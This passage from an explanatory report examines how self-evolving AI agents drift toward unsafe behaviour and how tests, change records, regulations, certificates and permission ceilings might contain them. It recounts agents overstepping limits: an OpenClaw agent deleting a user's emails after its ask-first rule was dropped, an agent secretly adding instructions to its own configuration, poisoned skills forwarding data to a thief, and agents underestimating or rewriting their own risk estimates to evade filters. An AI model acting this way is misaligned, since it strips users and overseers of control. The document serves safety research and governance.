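The first version is a reference point, but it may not be safe, because it may have had faults or the rules may have changed since. If the company has added new tests, it also has to run the first version on them, because an old score on different tests is a poor measure of drift. This requires a working copy of the first version, which may be impossible to keep if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

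### Paired twins

An assistant may be less safe than its first version because it changed itself, because the supplier updated the model, or because the company added a tool. A non-evolving twin like those in SEABench can help separate these explanations if the twin has the assistant's current model, tools and permissions.

Suppose the company gives both agents the same 200 tasks in a sealed copy of the mailbox, with these results:

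| | Twin safe | Twin unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved assistant safe | 180 | 3 |
| Evolved assistant unsafe | 12 | 5 |

As in SEABench, the useful evidence comes from the tasks that only one agent failed. Here there are 15, and the evolved assistant failed 12 of them. If self-change made no difference, the chance of it failing 12 or more would be about 1.8%. Self-change is therefore a likely cause, and the company can use the 12 cases to look for the responsible note or skill.

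Agents can respond differently to the same task on different runs, so a single failure is weak evidence of which change caused it. The company can repeat the 12 tasks several times, then remove one suspected skill and repeat them again. If the failures stop, that skill is probably the cause. If they continue, two changes may be producing the same fault, or the assistant may have copied the bad step into another skill.

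### Tests over long task sequences

If every task in a test starts from the same state, the test can't show how one task affects the next. Xu and Chen list the lack of long-term evaluation among the main gaps in research on agent security. Lin and colleagues likewise call for monitoring that follows an agent across generations.

The right length for a test depends on the agent's work. The office assistant loads its reminder skill once a month, so a two-week trial might never run it. A company can shorten the test by simulating a year of invoices, replies and month-ends in a few days. The test needs ordinary work as well as attacks, since a self-evolving agent can learn a bad lesson from either. It also needs resets, some misleading feedback and at least one rule change partway through.

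The assistant should face the same safety questions at several points during the year. A single test at the end would show that something had gone wrong but not when, and the company would have to search through all the changes made that year. The assistant must not learn from those questions. Otherwise it may learn to handle the test, and its score could overstate how well it behaves on other requests. One solution is to pause the sequence, test a copy of the assistant and then discard the copy.

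Simulating a year of the assistant's work may take thousands of model calls, and one run shows only one of many ways the year could have gone. A company could reserve these tests for major changes and use shorter sequences for smaller ones.

### Records of what each change was based on

Lin and colleagues recommend a verifiable record of every change, so that an investigator can trace a loss of safety to the event that caused it. For the office assistant, each record could contain:

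- the part that changed, with the old and new versions
- the emails, notes and tool results in the prompt when the assistant proposed the change
- the feedback that supported it
- the tests it passed, and who or what accepted it
- the other agents that received it

With these records, a company that discovers a thief's email can list every note and skill that the assistant wrote with that email in its prompt, and everything later derived from them, across all three departments. Without the records, it can only search for the thief's address, which will miss any skill that contains the same bad procedure in different words. In the version of Hermes that Lin and colleagues examined, approved skills reached other agents with no record of their origin and no way to restore an earlier version.

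The list will include many harmless changes, because an email can be in the prompt without influencing the result. That is acceptable after a theft, because reviewing 50 skills is better than missing a harmful one. The records belong where the assistant can't edit them, as do the tests and stored versions.

Records also create a privacy problem. Lin and colleagues warn that each generation of an agent can inherit personal data from the users of earlier ones, and a full log of prompts would hold even more. A company can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each email instead of its text. If the company later deletes an email, the reference still shows which changes came from it, but nobody can check what the email contained.

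### OWASP's list and NIST's unfinished guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a top ten list for agentic applications. Lin and colleagues use six of its categories to describe attackers' goals: goal hijacking, tool misuse, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents. A self-written skill could contribute to any of these. Their scheme also includes two threats that have no OWASP category and arise from repeated self-change: updates that consume computing power without limit, and personal profiles that grow as each version inherits the previous one's memory. The OWASP list is voluntary and describes risks, so a new skill doesn't trigger any duty under it.

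The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed guidance. In January, it asked the public for advice in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It has also announced an agent standards initiative, through which it plans to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has begun a series of articles on identity, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Checking identity alone would not reveal a change that an agent made to itself, since the office assistant can sign in with the same credentials before and after it rewrites a skill.

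In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST report from November, Hamin (2026) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Lin and colleagues combine steps and access tiers. The draft focuses on attacks on agents. It is meant to provide a common vocabulary for later standards, so it doesn't prescribe when to retest. NIST (2026) is accepting comments until December 18.

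The most likely source of a retesting rule is NIST's "overlays", which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of system. The catalog already contains controls for reviewing the security impact of a configuration change before it goes live. If an overlay counted a self-written skill as a configuration change, organizations that follow it would have to review each new skill before it goes live. But according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still only proposed use cases. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US agencies must now use for all AI.) NIST's description of the multi-agent case includes the ability to "adapt" among the agents' characteristics. "Adapt" could mean adjusting a plan during a task or permanently rewriting a skill.

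### Guidance on agents that escape control

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident, which in effect makes an incident a trigger for retesting. Others include collecting and keeping evidence and checking that the monitors work.

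However, these practices are triggered by an incident, not a change, so they apply only after something has gone wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An assistant that taught itself to skip a required approval could meet this definition once it acted on the habit. The skill that copies reminders to a thief probably would not, because the thief directed it by email. A company would handle that case as an ordinary cyberattack.

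### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

Of the requirements compared here, the EU AI Act deals most directly with AI systems that change themselves. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

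Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For example, if the provider documented that an assistant would adjust the wording and timing of its letters within stated limits, those adjustments would not need a new assessment. A skill that started sending customers' data to a new recipient would be hard to describe as determined in advance.

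The difficult cases lie between these two. A provider could write that "the agent may create new skills" and argue that this covers every new skill, but such a broad statement hardly determines any particular change. The more freedom an agent has to change itself, the less its provider can specify beforehand, so the exception suits a system that tunes a few settings better than one that rewrites its own program.

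Most office assistants would fall outside the rule because they aren't high-risk. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and for judging whether private individuals are creditworthy. If the assistant taught itself to rate private customers' credit to decide whom to chase first, it might become high-risk without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Article 12 also requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, to help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. Records of the changes a system makes to itself would serve this purpose.

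These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois takes a different approach. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced AI models must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law covers these developers but not a business that uses their models in an office assistant, so the assistant's new skill would not trigger an audit. If one of a developer's own agents changed itself, the next audit would still take place on its annual schedule.

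A yearly audit can check whether a developer keeps records, compares versions and retests after changes. It is less suited to finding a particular fault in an agent that changes quickly. An agent that saves one new skill a week will save about 52 between audits, and some harmful ones may be added and removed in that time.

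## How much self-change to allow and who sets the limits

Neither the EU's rule nor the Illinois audits would cover most office assistants, so for now the companies that build and use these assistants decide how far the assistants may change themselves. Researchers have proposed four ways to set the limits. Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build fully autonomous agents. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) calls for safety work before deployment. Feng and colleagues want an independent body to certify how autonomous an agent may be, and Su and colleagues want the agent to weigh risks in its own reasoning.

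### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues base their case on the unforeseen breaches that an agent could cause by writing and running its own code, for example by getting around a safeguard. They find no clear benefit that outweighs this risk, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

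Those people had independent evidence to consult, which an employee who sees only a short description of a new skill does not.

Agents that rewrite their own code are already useful, which is one objection to restricting self-change. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved this way, but within limits it could not edit, so its success doesn't show whether removing those limits would be worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so their objection would not cover a system like this one. Their position rules out unlimited self-change but gives little help in choosing the limits.

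### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues write about "open-ended" AI, which keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. Self-evolving agents have this property to some degree. For such systems, they argue, a safety check is valid only for a time. They define the estimated risk of an output A, such as a new skill, as

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

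where h(A) is the harm A causes and Mₜ is what the evaluator knows at time t. An output is acceptable if its risk is at most ε. The certification fails if one output passes and a later one exceeds ε.

As written, the formula uses the evaluator's knowledge at time t for both outputs, so it covers only later dangers that the evaluator could already estimate. But the argument is about the harder case, in which nobody can foresee the dangerous skill.

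Two incidents they cite show what can go wrong. In one, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after the harness shortened a long conversation and dropped the instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its owner noticed the change in behavior only two weeks later.

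Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They cite OpenClaw's rapid growth and the 512 vulnerabilities that an audit found in its skill registry. But one example isn't enough to show that the trade-off is unavoidable. In the SafeCoEvo experiment, evolving the protections made an agent both safer and more useful, so at least some systems can improve in several ways at once.

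Sheth and colleagues accept more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics, and they call for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems. Despite their title, they do not want to restrict development broadly. They also propose a budget for how much each output may differ from the last. For an agent that changes itself, this budget would also have to limit the total difference from the first version.

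### Certificates for an agent that keeps changing

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate applies to one set of specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, and to one working environment. The developer gives a certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will not act above the stated level. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, then runs private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes.

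Certification could reveal drift that ordinary performance tests miss. If the office assistant is certified to ask for approval before it sends messages, and then teaches itself that approval is usually unnecessary, it has moved above its certified autonomy level, even if its work has improved.

The certificate is difficult to keep valid because a change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate it. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, though Feng and colleagues would speed it up for minor updates. An assistant that saves a new skill every week might need a renewal every week. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes the same problem for robots, whose safety standards assume fixed behavior and offer no clear way to recertify a machine that keeps changing. It also notes that nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the operator is responsible for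 harm from a behavior that the robot developed itself.

A certificate could instead cover a defined range of changes. It might allow new letter templates but not new recipients, for example. The certifying body would then have to test the mechanism that enforces those limits as well as the agent's current behavior.

### Putting a price on risk

Su and colleagues call their design the Reflective Risk-Aware Agent Architecture, or R2A2. Before acting, the agent predicts the outcome of each possible action and estimates its reward and the harm it would cause. A filter blocks actions that look unsafe, and a reflection component reviews past decisions and adjusts later ones. As in their formula for autonomy risks, the aim is to maximize expected reward while keeping the expected harm of each kind below a limit.

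An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 500 has an expected cost of 0.5, so a limit of 1 allows it. If one unit is $1,000, the agent may risk $500,000 at those odds. If the agent takes this action in 1,000 separate tasks, each one is within the limit, but the chance of at least one such loss is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A company that could not survive the loss needs a separate rule on the worst case, such as a maximum payment that applies however unlikely an error seems.

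To balance reward against cost, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q_R(a) + λ(d − Q_C(a))

Q_R is the estimated reward, Q_C is the estimated cost, d is the limit and λ (lambda) is a price on risk. After each choice, the price changes to

λ + η(Q_C(a) − d), or to 0 if the result is negative

where η (eta) sets how fast the price moves. It rises when the chosen action costs more than the limit and falls when it costs less.

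For example, the office assistant might choose between sending all its reminders at once, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, and checking each one first, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The limit is 1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. Sending everything scores higher, 10 to 8, but its cost exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises to 1. Checking then scores higher, 8.5 to 8. Because checking costs 0.5 less than the limit, λ falls to 0.75, and sending everything scores higher again. Over many repetitions, the assistant settles into sending everything one time in five, which keeps the average cost at the limit of 1.

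The penalty therefore keeps the average within the limit but allows individual actions that exceed it. The filter is meant to stop those actions, but it also depends on the agent's estimates.

### When the agent can change its own estimate

If the assistant estimates the cost of sending everything at 0.3 instead of 3, that one error defeats both protections, because the action passes the filter and is chosen at any price.

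The error can also arise without an attacker. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious loss, there is an 82% chance that 200 attempts will cause none. An agent that learns from experience might conclude that the action is safe. Selection among versions of the agent can make this worse, because a version that underestimates risk can take more actions and may earn more reward until a loss occurs.

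Su and colleagues acknowledge that self-reflection changes the agent's decision rule over time, which breaks an assumption of the standard mathematics and complicates long-term guarantees. They recommend limits on self-modification and "external veto layers". Yet the guarantee they cite, that R2A2 will come close to respecting its limits, comes from the same mathematics, so it may not hold for an agent that rewrites its own cost estimates.

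One remedy is to keep the cost estimator, the limits and the filter where the agent cannot edit them, and to check the estimates against losses recorded by another system. The agent could still reason about risk, but its safety would no longer depend on that reasoning alone.

Su and colleagues report no experiment with R2A2, and no one else appears to have published a test of it. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a related component, a guard that predicts the result of an agent's next step and then allows, holds or blocks it. Results for such a guard would not show whether the whole R2A2 architecture works.

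### What self-change can offer

An agent that can edit only its notes, prompts and skills cannot fix some faults. *MOSS* (2026) gives the examples of messages sent to the wrong place and corrupted session records, which come from errors in the program. Unless the agent can change its own program, users have to wait for a developer to fix these errors.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that makes such repairs. One copy, named Hope, ran for 161 days and dealt with about 3,600 people. When users complained that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. It also found that its code reviews were failing because they exceeded the model's context window, and rewrote the part that prepared them.

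The evidence that self-change improved its performance is weaker. An Ouroboros agent scored 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult computer tasks, but the researchers had switched self-change off for the test and did not compare the agent with a version that had never evolved. On software problems, it solved 58.2% and OpenAI's Codex, using the same model, solved 59.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A self-developed harness can therefore compete with one that people designed, but this result does not show that it is better. In SEABench, a more direct comparison, evolved agents completed more tasks than their non-evolving twins but also failed more often on safety.

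### What human approval catches

Human approval also has drawbacks, and at scale it may catch few dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

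People and the automatic check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. This is a strong argument against asking a person about every small step, but weaker evidence about self-change, because the testers were not working on their own projects and the requests concerned single commands. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, so people may examine proposed skills more closely than commands, especially if they see only a few skills.

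The automatic check is not reliable enough on its own either. It missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks even after Anthropic strengthened it, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Free notes and approved code

A common compromise lets an agent change some parts of itself freely and requires approval for others. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Google's Gemini CLI asks for approval before it applies any memory or skill it has extracted automatically. Claude Code writes notes about a project without asking but lets the user read and edit them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would allow new skills after a sandbox test and a human review but rule out changes to model weights in production systems.

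This arrangement reserves reviewers' time for the changes that are hardest to undo. But notes can do serious harm too, as the forged bank account and the SE-Agent experiment showed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also argues that an agent cannot exceed its original scope if it builds skills only from approved tools. Such skills add no new tools, but they can combine approved ones in ways that exceed that scope. For example, an agent with one tool that reads mail and another that sends it can steal data. A better test for changes to an agent's notes or code is whether they add something consequential, such as a new recipient.

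### Parts the agent cannot edit

Another arrangement leaves most of the agent open to change and protects the parts that judge or stop it. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent can revise its memory system, but a fixed gate compares each revision with the current version. The comparison includes tasks that the current version already solves, so a revision cannot break them unnoticed. The gate protects only what its tests measure. In *Argus* (2026), one role proposes a memory or skill and a reviewer saves it. If both roles run on the same model, they may make the same mistake.

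Ouroboros lets its owner choose among three modes. "Light" blocks all changes to the agent's own code. "Advanced" allows ordinary changes but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" allows changes to those files too, after review. In every mode, the spending limit and the emergency stop are outside the agent's control. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of Hope resisting shutdown. Its reviewers, which are also language models, blocked 63.5% of recent self-edits, but that figure does not measure how many harmful changes got through.

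Protecting files is not enough if the agent can choose its own model. By switching to another provider, it could gain abilities or lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests without changing any protected file. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a setting that needs an audit.

### Permission that grows below a fixed ceiling

Some frameworks give agents more authority as they prove reliable, as companies often do with new employees. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues against letting good performance raise the final limit on an agent's authority. The agent often produces the evidence of its success, and being good at a task does not make it resistant to attack.

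They propose a ceiling that only the user can change. The agent's current permissions are

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the proposed set of permissions, B is the ceiling and ∩ keeps only what is in both. Permissions can shrink at any time but can grow only on specified evidence. The office assistant might begin by drafting reminders and later earn the right to send them to known customers. If payments are not in B, no record of good work can give it the power to make one.

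A separate list states which kinds of change to the agent leave the permission in force. Adding a note might be on the list, while adding a network tool would suspend the permission until the user renews it. This catches cases in which the agent stays within its ceiling but has changed too much for the user's original approval to apply.

Zhang and Zhang prove that self-change cannot take the agent beyond the ceiling if an outside monitor sees every protected action, judges its effects correctly and cannot be altered by the agent. The proof does not cover harm below the ceiling, such as a reminder sent to the wrong customer. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how the method works in practice.

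A company also needs more evidence than a good first month before granting an agent permission. An agent with a 1% chance of a serious error per task still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 tasks without a serious error. If the agent rewrites itself during those tasks, part of the record comes from earlier versions, not the current one.

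Withdrawing permission is easier to automate. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For a self-evolving agent, the company would also have to restore an earlier version, because revoking permission to write skills doesn't remove the harmful ones already saved. People can also step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for actions they can watch, but less well for a skill the agent saves in the background.

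### Evidence that would favor each approach

A company or research group could compare these arrangements by running copies of one assistant through the same simulated year of work under different rules. It would need to count harmful outcomes, completed tasks and hours of human review. Zhang and Zhang suggest further measures, including how often a changed agent acts outside its original permission and how often a harmless change triggers a suspension. The table shows which results would favor each approach.

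| Approach | Results that would favor it |
|---|---|
| No full autonomy | Agents with fixed limits do nearly as much useful work as agents without them, and cause far fewer breaches |
| Safety before deployment | Long trials before release reveal serious faults that short tests miss |
| Autonomy certificates | Certified levels predict how agents behave in use, and renewals keep pace with their changes |
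| Safety in the agent's reasoning | An R2A2 agent stays within its limits after attacks on its cost estimates, and does better than the same agent with outside limits alone |
| Free notes, approved code | Notes cause little harm, and reviewers still catch harmful code after hundreds of harmless proposals |
| Parts the agent cannot edit | Agents keep improving without access to the protected parts, and their changes do not get around them |
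| Permission in steps | A clean record predicts safe behavior after the agent gains more freedom and changes itself again |
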